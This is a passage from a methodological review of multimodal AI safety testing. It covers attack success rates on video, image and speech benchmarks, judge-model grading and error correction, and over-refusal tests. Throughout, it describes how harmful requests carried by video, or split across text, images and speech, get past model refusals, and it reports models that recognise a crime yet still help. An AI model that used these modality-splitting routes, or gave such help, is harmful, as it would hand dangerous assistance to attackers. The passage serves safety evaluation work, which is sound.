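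LLaVA-Video's exact rates are also in some doubt. People who checked a sample of the judge model's decisions found that it had wrongly marked 33.5% of LLaVA-Video's harmless answers as harmful, compared with 4.5% of GPT-4o's. The rise with more frames may still be real, but the ASR is probably too high at both the lowest and highest frame counts.

### V-DEAL's four conditions

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether models that answer harmless-sounding questions fail to recognise the crime in the video, or recognise it and answer anyway. They sent six models explicit and harmless-sounding questions, both as text alone and with a harmful video.

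Their 5,020 video samples came from three benchmarks, including Video-SafetyBench and Omni-SafetyBench. The models were open-source and small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and received eight frames from each video. GPT-4o-mini classified every answer as harmful, a refusal, or safe, which meant harmless without being a refusal. These are the averages over the six models:

| Condition | Harmful | Refusal | Safe |
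|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit question, no video | 14.2% | 77.0% | 8.8% |
| Harmless-sounding question, no video | 12.4% | 41.5% | 46.2% |
| Explicit question with harmful video | 35.8% | 53.1% | 11.1% |
| Harmless-sounding question with harmful video | 48.3% | 14.2% | 37.4% |

Adding a video to the explicit questions more than doubled the ASR, although the text already stated the danger. With the video attached, replacing the explicit question with a harmless-sounding one reduced refusals by 39 points but raised the ASR by only 12.5 points. Safe answers replaced most of those refusals, so counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have given an ASR of about 86%.

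The pattern did not hold for every model. MiniCPM-V-4.5 gave harmful answers more often to explicit questions with a video (64.2%) than to harmless-sounding ones (55.2%). Adding a video to explicit questions slightly reduced the ASR of MiniCPM-o-4.5, from 24.7% to 20.2%.

Qwen2-VL-7B refused 91.3% of the harmless-sounding questions when no video was attached. But the model may often have been replying that it had no video to look at, and the judge could have labelled such replies as refusals.

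The rates also depend on how researchers run the test. Three of the six models had also been tested in Video-SafetyBench, where their ASR on harmless-sounding questions was 20 to 26 points higher than in V-DEAL. V-DEAL used additional videos, half as many frames and a different judge, and any of these could explain the gap.

### Did the models see the danger?

Zhang and colleagues think the failures happen because the model's recognition that the video is harmful doesn't trigger a refusal strongly enough.

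To test understanding, the researchers asked each model to describe the setting, the number of people, any weapons and any physical contact. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.5%, but these figures overstate how well the models understood the videos. If few of the videos contain a visible weapon, a model can score well by usually answering that there is none. On a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight, the models scored only 0.73 to 0.81 out of 1 for weapons, despite accuracies of about 96% to 98%. A stronger model supplied the reference answers for these tests, so its mistakes could affect the scores.

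A more direct test asked whether the models recognised the harmful intent in 300 Video-SafetyBench clips. Their answers matched the reference at least partly in 89.9% of cases, with a range of 82.3% to 95.7% between models. If these rates hold for the full set of videos, they limit how much of the problem failures of perception can explain. Let *H* be a model's ASR with harmful videos and harmless-sounding questions, and *M* the share of videos whose intent it missed. Then

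$$\text{share recognised and answered harmfully} \geq H - M$$

Qwen2-VL-7B had an ASR of 59.1% and missed the intent in 17.7% of the clips. Even if every missed clip led to a harmful answer, the model must have recognised the danger and still given harmful help in at least 41% of cases. The same calculation gives minimums of 29% to 49% for the other five models. These are rough estimates, because the researchers counted partial matches and measured *M* on a small sample from just one of the benchmarks.

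The models' behaviour is further evidence of this. They gave harmful answers to 12.4% of the harmless-sounding questions without the video and 48.3% with it. To explain an act that the question doesn't name, a model must have identified it from the video. An inability to recognise what the video shows therefore can't account for most of these failures.

But a model that recognises an act when asked to describe it may not consider whether the act is wrong when asked to help with it. In the test of intent, the models were prompted to think about what the video meant, while a user's question prompts them to carry out a task. A tester could examine this more closely by recording, for each video, whether the model understood it and whether the attack succeeded, then calculating a conditional attack success rate (C-ASR) over the videos that the model understood. Zhang and colleagues instead compare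 averages for each model, and six averages can't show whether a model fails on the same videos that it misunderstands.

### Evidence from inside the models

Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly each request activated the refusal direction in a model's internal vectors. They identified this direction using other text and image tests, then scored the requests in all four conditions. In every model, a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question scored lower than an explicit question without a video. This fits their claim that danger in a video triggers refusal more weakly than danger in words.

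However, the scores are less reliable for comparing text with video. When the researchers added a video to explicit questions, InternVL3.5-8B's average score rose from 3.7 to 30.2, which should mean more refusals, but its refusal rate fell from 82.7% to 53.1%. The same score evidently indicates a different likelihood of refusal with and without a video, although the direction did separate refusals from other answers well among video requests.

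The experiment should also have included a harmless video as a control, because attaching any image or video can shift a model's internal vectors. In four of the six models, the harmless-sounding question scored higher with the harmful video than without it, but a video of someone making tea might have produced a similar increase.

Finally, the researchers instructed the models to summarise the visual evidence and take it into account when deciding whether to help. On half of the samples, this lowered the average ASR from 48.3% to 0.8% without changing the models or the videos. The models must therefore have been able to extract enough from the eight frames to respond safely, which is good evidence that perception was not the only problem. Liu and colleagues had tried a more general instruction to check the input for dangerous content, which lowered the ASR of Qwen2.5-VL-72B only from 74.0%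 to 60.9%. Asking for a summary of the evidence may explain the larger drop, although the two tests used different models and judges.

The improvement could also have come partly from indiscriminate refusal. InternVideo2.5-8B refused 99.1% of the requests with the new instruction, and 100% when the researchers added eight worked examples. All of these requests involved harmful videos, so the test didn't measure how often the instruction would block a harmless one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results are more encouraging, because it refused only 36.8% of the requests and gave safe answers to another 62.9%.

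The faulty-link account fits these six models better than the explanation that they fail to detect the danger. But the account is loose, and information can also be lost before a model forms its answer. Cao and colleagues found that one small video model's visual encoder identified harmful footage more accurately on its own than the complete model did.

### Tests with real footage

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 990 pairs of videos and questions, using both real and generated footage. The questions asked the models to describe the video, or to extend or help with its harmful purpose. GPT-4o judged the answers using detailed descriptions of the videos and agreed with human raters 88% of the time.

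The commercial models were again safer than the open-source ones, and Potter and colleagues found no correlation between model size and safety. Both results match those from Video-SafetyBench, so they are less likely to be a product of using generated footage. The safer commercial models, including Claude and GPT, remained weak on some requests about illegal or regulated activities, particularly fraud and deception. Amazon's Nova seldom refused but gave harmful answers less often than its low refusal rate would suggest.

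The headline rates in *VMDT* combine real and generated videos, so they don't show whether models respond differently to the two. Like OutSafe-Bench, *VMDT* has questions that only ask for a description, which journalists and content moderators may legitimately need.

Other research tests whether models notice harmful content. *HarmVideoBench* (2026) tests how well they understand harmful videos, and *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) examines how moderation models miss harm that is spread across a video. Both abilities matter for filtering uploads, but V-DEAL's results suggest that a model that recognises a crime may still help with it.

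None of these refusal tests covers the leading commercial models of late 2026. Video-SafetyBench and *VMDT* both date from 2025. V-DEAL is recent, but the six models it tested are small enough to run on a single good computer. Commercial models have improved on image requests since early 2025, so they may well have improved on video too, but we can't tell how much from the older rates.

### What generated videos can and cannot show

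Generated footage lets researchers depict a kidnapping or an attack without distributing a recording of a real victim. They can also cover rare events and make many clips of the same length and quality. Real footage of someone building a chemical or nuclear weapon is scarce, and publishing it could be dangerous.

The main drawback of generated clips is that they may be too easy to understand. Liu and colleagues revised their clips until the harmful aim was clear, while real recordings are often dark, shaky or cluttered with irrelevant activity. V-DEAL's test of whether models recognize intent used these same clips, so the recognition rate of about 90% may not hold for phone recordings. Models could misunderstand real footage much more often, even if they also fail to refuse some harmful requests they do understand.

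Some generated clips also contain little action, because GPT-4o was instructed to use a camera movement, such as a zoom, when the subject was an object or text. A zoom on a weapon is close to a photograph and barely tests whether a model can follow a sequence of events. GPT-4o could also add writing to objects, so a model might detect the danger from the text alone.

A generated clip of someone assembling a device may also show steps that would fail in reality, because video generators are built to produce plausible pictures and don't check the chemistry or engineering. Researchers can use such a clip to test whether a model agrees to explain the process, but not whether it could turn a genuine demonstration into usable instructions. They could test that ability safely with recordings of harmless procedures of similar difficulty, such as repairing a machine, and have an expert check the instructions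 against the footage.

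## Running the models and grading the answers

The same test items can produce very different scores depending on how the tester runs the model and who grades the answers. Other researchers can't interpret or reproduce an attack success rate (ASR) unless the tester records both.

### Settings that change the result

| Setting | Why it matters | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| App or API | A consumer app may add instructions, tools and filters that are absent from the API, the interface through which programs send requests | Product, exact model version, date and type of account |
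| External filters | A separate classifier may block a request that the model would have answered | Which filters were active, and how many requests they blocked |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions can make a model more or less cautious | The full text, or a note that there was none |
| Reasoning mode | A model may refuse more or less often when it reasons first | On or off, and any limit on length |
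| Sampling temperature | Higher temperatures make answers vary more | Temperature, other sampling settings and random seed |
| Number of attempts | More attempts give the model more chances to fail | Attempts per request, and the rule for combining them |

The tester should record the date because companies can update a hosted model or its filters without renaming the product. For images and video, the tester should also record the resolution and the frames the model received.

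Adding one sentence to the prompt can raise or lower a model's score considerably. In *When Helpers Become Hazards*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) told three models before each question to refuse anything unsafe and explain why. Their benchmark, SaLAD, counts an answer to a risky question as correct if it warns the user about the danger. The share of correct answers to these questions rose from 28.5% to 46% for InternVL2.5-8B-MPO but fell from 32% to 24.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama's share of acceptable answers to harmless questions also fell, from 94% to 67%.

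Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful text requests to four small models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received different verdicts from the judge model across the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the seed altered the verdict on 5.1% of requests at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one. Some variation remains at zero because of tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and inconsistency in the judge model.

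These figures may overstate the instability for extreme risks, because copyright requests were by far the least stable group. Of those, 89% were classed as unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests.

### Counting repeated attempts

If a request has a chance *p* of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *K* attempts is

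$$P = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same model could therefore have an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% in a test that allows one attempt and 40% in a test that allows ten.

This calculation assumes that every request has the same 5% chance of being answered on each attempt. If the model always answers the same 5% of requests and always refuses the rest, the ASR stays at 5% however many times the tester asks. Real models probably fall between these extremes, so testers should repeat each request instead of estimating the result from a single attempt.

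Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, with 50 plainly worded harmful requests. In their baseline test, none of the requests succeeded under any of three grading methods. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, a judge model counted 50% of the requests as successful attacks, and a search for refusal phrases counted all of them.

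Some of those successes may be grading errors, which also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of ten answers for about 40% of requests, even if the model never gives harmful help. A person should therefore check the flagged answers when a test allows many attempts.

Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is enough to show how a model usually responds, but finding rare failures takes many more attempts. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, a tester needs 69 attempts for an even chance of seeing one.

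### What the rubric should measure

The rubric, or written rules for grading, should separate at least refusals, harmful help, safe help and misunderstandings. Safe help is useful without adding to the danger, such as first-aid advice for someone exposed to a toxic substance. Labelling misunderstandings lets the tester leave them out when calculating a conditional attack success rate (C-ASR). Blocked requests and empty replies also need their own labels.

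Harmful help also varies in how useful it is. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a widely used rubric, StrongREJECT, to measure this. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

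An answer that cheerfully agrees to help but gives no details gets the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness, so it scores zero, the same as a refusal. An answer that begins with a lecture on ethics but is rated 5 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores 0.875. The second answer is less compliant in tone but much more useful to someone planning harm.

Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grader that searched for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank the methods of eliciting harmful answers in the opposite order from the human raters.

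The models in that comparison are now obsolete, but phrase searches still have the same weakness. In one set of 150 cases, Nguyen and colleagues found a success rate of 96% with a phrase search and 2.7% with a judge following the StrongREJECT rubric. They read 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely restated the request. A trained classifier gave a success rate of 62.7% for the same set. On a different set, the classifier gave 0% and the rubric judge gave 37.3%, so neither was consistently stricter.

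A convincing answer may still be wrong, so *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a modified rubric that rates how correct the answer is, with the top rating for instructions that would almost certainly work. Correctness is closer to what makes an answer dangerous, but a judge model can't rate it reliably in a subject the model doesn't know well, so specialists should check a sample of the chemistry and biology answers. Testers can check code by running it.

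### Checking the judge against people

Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers usually have them grade a sample and compare their labels with the judge model's. The graders should work separately, without knowing which model wrote each answer or how the judge labelled it.

For example, *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, reports these labels for 500 answers:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
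|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge agreed with people on 454 answers, or 90.8%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each side uses each label. In this case *p*ₑ is 51.2%, which gives a kappa of 0.81. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

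Neither figure shows whether the judge more often misses unsafe answers or wrongly flags safe ones. This judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so it made the models look more dangerous than they were. By contrast, in *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights test, judges based on Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. With one set of instructions, Fanar missed about 14 violations for every acceptable answer it flagged.

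In *UDHRBench*, another judge's safety filter often stopped it from grading the violations. This can distort an ASR. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are harmful and the judge refuses to grade ten of those. If the tester drops the ungraded answers, the ASR comes out as 10/90, or 11%, instead of 20%.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges' overall agreement with human raters ranged from 62% to 71%, but every judge fell below 60% on self-harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. A judge that does well on a whole benchmark may therefore do badly on its weapons items, so testers should check the judge's accuracy on extreme-risk categories separately.

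A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Lou and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with people on 93.9% of SaLAD answers, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5, which was too strict about whether an answer matched the reference warning. Agreement fell to about 75% when they replaced the two labels, correct and incorrect, with seven more detailed ones, so they had people grade the answers for that part of the study.

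### Correcting for the judge's errors

Once people have graded a sample, the tester can estimate how far the judge's errors distort the ASR. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. The judge's observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

$$\text{observed}=\text{true}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

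Rearranging this gives a correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for judge models:

$$\text{true}=\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Suppose the observed ASR is 12% and the judge's specificity is 0.95. The corrected ASR is 8.2% (0.07/0.85) if the judge's sensitivity is 0.90, and 12.7% (0.07/0.55) if its sensitivity is 0.60.

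A judge that is less sensitive on video can therefore hide a difference between input types. If its sensitivity is 0.90 on text and 0.60 on video, an observed ASR of 12% for both would correspond to a true ASR of 8.2% for text and 12.7% for video. The same judge can also create an apparent difference. If the true ASR is 20% for both, the observed ASR would be 22% for text and 16% for video.

The tester needs a separate correction for each input type. Suppose the true ASR is 20% on text and 22% on video. The judge would report 22% for text and 17.1% for video. Applying the text correction to both would give 20% and 14.2%, which makes video look about six points safer when it's two points more dangerous. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar reversal in real data when comparing two models' answers to biology questions with a shared correction. The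 same algebra applies to comparisons between input types.

The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because the tester has only estimated the sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

*p* is the observed rate over *n* answers, *θ̂* is the corrected rate, *q*₀ is specificity and *q*₁ is sensitivity. People labelled *m*₀ answers as not harmful and *m*₁ as harmful. With 1,000 test answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the 8.2% in the example has a margin of error of about 5.2 points. The 12.7% has a margin of about 8 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

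Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. When few answers are harmful, false alarms make up much of the observed ASR even if their rate is low. Labelling 400 harmless answers instead of 100 would reduce the first margin to about 3.4 points.

### How well models recognise unsafe content

Omni-UBench, released in October 2026, provides evidence that some models are much worse at detecting unsafe content in video. Wang and colleagues tested general models and dedicated filters. The table shows recall, the share of unsafe requests that the models and filters flagged. The averages cover 15 models, or 13 where the request includes video.

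| Form of request | Average | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | GuardReasoner-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86% | 92% | 89% | 87% |
| Image | 89% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Video | 42% | 31% | 65% | 8% |
| Text and image | 83% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| Text and video | 76% | 86% | 79% | 73% |

The average recall for video alone overstates how well the models detect unsafe videos. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MultiGuard flagged 100% and 98% of the unsafe videos, but they also flagged about half of the clips that the researchers had blanked out. Without those two models, the average is 31%. Recall was much higher when text accompanied the video, so the models may have relied on the words.

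The high average for images doesn't hold for every kind of image request either. On an older test in which the picture and the text are each harmless on their own, average recall was only 39%.

These models classified requests. Grading answers to video requests may be easier, because the harmful content is often in the text of the answer and the judge can read a written description of the video, as in Potter and colleagues' tests. But a judge that receives neither the video nor a description may be unable to identify "the device shown". The 42% is a good reason to check a judge separately on video, but it isn't an estimate of the judge's sensitivity.

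*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tested safety classifiers, called guard models, on both requests and answers, but not on video. It reports F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flagged items that are unsafe, so false alarms lower the score.

| Guard model | Images and image requests | Answers about images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | 80.6% | 77.7% | 83.7% |
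| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 78.3% | 69.0% | 78.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B | 68.2% | 73.9% | 79.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.3% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 25.2% | 37.3% | 71.7% |

All 13 multimodal guards in the study scored higher in the text column than in either of the other columns. The columns use different test sets, so input type may not explain the whole gap. The SafeAtlas team tuned its own guard's threshold on validation data from some of the benchmarks, which may have helped that guard come first.

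The team trained its guard on 1.5 million examples, graded on a five-level scale of risk. For requests and answers, the grades came from three existing guards that often disagreed, one of which was Llama Guard 4. Human reviewers judged 94.3% of 4,500 sampled examples to be correct. But in a separate check, the five-level labels matched people's exactly in only 52.5% of cases and were within one level in 83.8%. A small difference between two models on such a scale may therefore mean very little.

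### Testing over-refusal with images

Some over-refusal tests pair harmless images with suspicious wording. In Omni-UBench, models acting as filters wrongly flagged an average of 17% of ordinary image questions and 15% of ordinary video questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with harmless prompts worded like attacks, the rates rose to 46% and 39%. These are rates for filters, so an assistant may refuse the same questions more or less often.

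As in text tests, testers can pair each dangerous image with a harmless one and ask the same question about both. A model that refuses only the dangerous version must be using the image.

SaLAD, which Lou and colleagues released in January 2026, tests models on 2,013 image questions, of which 1,070 involve an everyday danger and 943 are safe. In one risky example, the user asks for directions and attaches a photograph of a badly flooded street. A model gets credit for such a question only if it identifies and explains the danger, so a bare refusal counts as wrong. On the safe questions, refusals and unnecessary warnings count as wrong.

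The 18 models averaged 30.7% on the risky questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 57.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 55.1% and GPT-4o with 53.8%. All three scored above 99% on the safe questions, so they rarely refused or warned users unnecessarily. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Few of the failures are refusals. When people graded Claude's answers in more detail, 39.8% of its replies to risky questions had no safety warning, while only 0.6% were bare refusals. Training a model to refuse more often can lower its score on this test. After Llama 3.2 Vision was trained on VLGuard, a dataset of safe responses, its score fell from 32% to 29.5% on risky questions and from 94% to 54.5% on safe ones.

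Lou and colleagues designed SaLAD to prevent models from answering from the text alone, but three models still scored between 22% and 24.5% on a sample of the risky questions without the images. They scored only 6.5 to 9.5 percentage points higher with the images. The text of some questions may hint at the danger, or the judge may have accepted general warnings. Part of a model's score may therefore reflect a habit of adding safety advice rather than an understanding of the image.

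Rewarding warnings makes sense when the user is the person at risk and would want to avoid an accident. For requests about weapons or malicious code, the rubric should ignore warnings, as He and colleagues did in their chemistry grading.

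## Comparing results between input types

A model might have an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% on a text benchmark and 40% on an image benchmark even if images are no riskier, because the benchmarks also differ in their requests, mix of risk categories, judge and rule for counting a success. For example, USB kept only requests that had already drawn a harmful answer from at least one model, and SceneSafetyBench gave each model three chances to fail. Both choices raise the ASR regardless of input type.

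### An example from January 2026

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on text alone and on images with text. It used standard benchmarks and "adversarial" tests, which apply known techniques for getting around refusals. The table shows the share of safe responses for four of the models.

| Model | Text, standard | Images, standard | Text, adversarial | Images, adversarial |
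|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 92.1% | 54.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 82.5% | 41.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 83.3% | 33.4% | 78.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 68.0% | 46.4% | 68.3% |

In the standard tests, images seem to make Gemini 3 Pro less safe and Qwen3-VL slightly safer, with little effect on the other two models. In the adversarial tests, they seem to make all four models much safer, by 22 to 45 percentage points. The most likely reason for the contradiction is that the text and image columns come from different tests.

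The standard text score is the average of five written benchmarks. One of them, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes. It contains no dangerous requests, and a response counts as "safe" if it is the correct answer. Qwen3-VL scored 45% on BBQ and between 77% and 97% on the other four. Excluding BBQ would raise its text average to 89.0%, and the model would then appear about six points less safe with images than with text, instead of three points safer.

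Ma and colleagues also used another Qwen model to remove easy items from three of the text benchmarks, including BBQ. The remaining items may be unusually hard for Qwen models, which would put Qwen3-VL at a disadvantage on text.

In the adversarial text test, the researchers applied 30 techniques to each of 100 harmful requests and averaged the results. If a request counted as safe only when the model withstood all 30 techniques, GPT-5.2's score would be 6% instead of 54.3%. An image test with fewer or weaker techniques would give higher scores even if the models handled images no better than text.

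The table is more useful for comparing models within a column. GPT-5.2 ranked first in all four columns, which is good evidence that it was safer than the other models, although developers have since released newer ones.

### Eleven versions of one request

Matched items are versions of one request that differ only in input type. If a model refuses the text version but answers the video version, the subject can't explain the difference, because it's the same in both.

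Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, built a matched benchmark called AdvBench-Omni from 520 harmful requests in an older text benchmark. Each request has 11 versions. Four give the whole request in a single form: text, a picture of the written words, a video of the written words, or speech. The other seven combine two or three forms, so the model has to put the request together from its parts. They also made 11 versions of each of 500 harmless requests.

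The researchers used pictures of words rather than generated pictures because an image generator can omit or change part of a request. To check this choice, they compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's internal vectors for each version with its vectors for the original text, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Versions that used one input type scored above 0.85 in most of the model's layers, and versions that combined types dipped to about 0.80 before recovering. Versions with generated pictures fell to about 0.6. This suggests that pictures of words preserve the meaning better, although the vectors can also differ because the model reads a picture badly.

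The exact match makes the comparison less realistic, because a picture of written words doesn't test whether a model recognises a weapon in a photograph.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused about 97% of the harmful requests that used a single input type. It refused 83.7% of those that combined text with speech, 78.9% of those that combined text with an image, and 74.2% of those that combined text with video. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused only about half of the combined requests.

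The combined versions are also less direct, so Wang and colleagues' design doesn't establish their conclusion that the interaction between input types alone causes the drop in refusals. Turning the whole request into a picture made little difference to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so the drop can't come from using an image alone. A tester could separate the effect of the interaction from that of indirect wording by adding a text-only version that is as indirect as the combined ones. If refusals fell by the same amount, the indirect wording would explain the result.

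### Omni-SafetyBench's 24 versions

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contains 24 versions of each of 972 harmful requests, or 23,328 items in total. The image and video versions show generated scenes, written words, or both. Fifteen of the 24 versions include speech, so averages over the benchmark reflect audio as well as text, images and video. The eight risk categories include illegal activity, physical harm and malware, but weapons have no separate category.

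Generated scenes are more realistic than pictures of words but harder to match to the original request. Two AI models checked each scene, and both accepted 80.6% of the images and 73.5% of the videos on the first attempt. Pan and colleagues regenerated the rest and had people review those that still failed.

To keep misunderstandings from counting as safe behaviour, the researchers also asked the model a harmless question about what each input showed. Five judge models compared its description with the original request and voted on whether it had understood, with people reviewing the close votes. The conditional attack success rate (C-ASR) is then

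$$\text{C-ASR}=\frac{N_{\text{harmful and understood}}}{N_{\text{understood}}}$$

The conditional refusal rate (C-RR) is the share of those same requests that the model refused. Pan and colleagues combine the two rates into a safety score for each version:

$$s=\frac{(1-\text{C-ASR})(1+0.5\times\text{C-RR})}{1.5}$$

The formula scores refusals higher than safe help. A model that refuses every harmful request scores 1, while one that always finds a safe way to answer scores only 0.67.

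The cross-modal consistency score measures how much the safety score varies between versions. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores, then

$$\text{consistency}=e^{-5\sigma}$$

The result is 1 if all the versions have the same safety score, 0.78 if the standard deviation is 0.05, and 0.61 if it is 0.10.

The table gives the C-ASR for seven of the 11 models. The "one form" column covers text, image, video or speech alone. The "three forms" column covers text and speech together with either an image or a video.

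| Model | One form | Two forms | Three forms | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 0.83 |

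All 11 models had a higher C-ASR with three forms than with one. The increase was four points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but more than 20 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, so a newer model isn't necessarily more consistent.

A high consistency score doesn't mean a model is safe. Unified-IO2 had the highest score because it gave harmful help at a similarly high rate in every form. For Gemini 3 Pro, the C-ASR is a better guide than the consistency score, which is doubtful because the published safety scores behind it don't fit the formula. With three forms, for example, the model's published safety score is 0.75, but the formula gives about 0.64 from its C-ASR and refusal rate.

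These groups are too broad to show how results change when a request moves from text to an image. Pan and colleagues report that comparison for MiniCPM-o-2.6, whose C-ASR rose from 15.6% with text alone to 62.3% when an image of written words carried part of the request. Its refusal rate over the same understood requests fell from 66.5% to 28.3%.

### When the two success rates disagree

The ASR and C-ASR can put two input types in opposite orders. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 matched requests as text and as video, and all the harmful answers are to requests that it understood:

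| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 100 | 100 |
| Understood | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful answers | 20 | 15 |
| ASR | 20% | 15% |
| C-ASR | 20% | 30% |

Video is less risky when measured by ASR, which is how often the current model gives harmful help in response to these requests, but more risky when measured by C-ASR, which counts only the requests the model understood.

The C-ASR is especially important for a developer planning to improve the model's vision. If the next version understood all 100 videos and its C-ASR stayed at 30%, its ASR on video would double from 15% to 30%, even though its refusals would be no weaker.

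However, the C-ASR can undo the matching, because the 50 videos that the model understood may show things that it tends to answer harmfully in any form. If the text versions of those 50 requests also drew 15 harmful answers, the C-ASR on them would be 30% for both text and video, and video would have had no effect. Pan and colleagues calculate each version's rate over the requests that the model understood in that version, so their results may have this problem. It would be better to compare rates over the requests that the model understood in both forms.

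The test of understanding is also imperfect because, as in the video tests, a model may describe an act correctly without assessing whether it is harmful.

### CSR-Bench's text-only control

For the CSR-Bench tests, Liu and colleagues had Gemini combine each image and question into one written sentence with the same meaning. They then subtracted each model's score on the sentence from its score on the original pair, so a negative gap means the model did worse with the image.

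On harmful requests, 12 of the 13 models in this comparison were less safe with the image. Their safety scores were lower by between 0.2 points (Qwen3-VL-8B) and 13.8 points (Ovis2.5-9B). Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model of the 13, scored 8.3 points lower. The remaining model, MiniCPM-4.5, scored 4.7 points higher with the image.

The images account for a fairly small part of the models' failures. On average, the 13 models responded safely to about 58% of the text versions and 51% of the versions with images. Even if developers removed the effect of the images, the models would still fail on about two in five of these requests.

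All 13 models also did worse with images on the harmless requests that test over-refusal, by between 1.0 and 19.6 points. This suggests that images made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more willing to answer, which should have raised these scores. The drop fits the earlier finding that images can reduce the internal separation between requests a model refuses and requests it answers. It would also happen if the models misunderstood some of the pictures.

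The control changes more than the input type. In many CSR-Bench items, neither the image nor the question is harmful alone, and the model has to combine them to see the danger. In the control, Gemini has already combined them in the written sentence, so some of the gap may come from the model reasoning poorly about how the image and question fit together.

### Images of requests in ten languages

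*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of image in ten languages. Across 11 open-source models, the average attack success rate was 21.2% for pictures without words, 35.5% for images of written words, and about 40% for images that combined the two.

Images without text had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in all seven model families in the study, probably because text states the subject directly, while an image leaves the model to infer what the user wants. An ordinary ASR counts a misunderstood prompt as a failed attack, so these results may make images without text look safer than they are.

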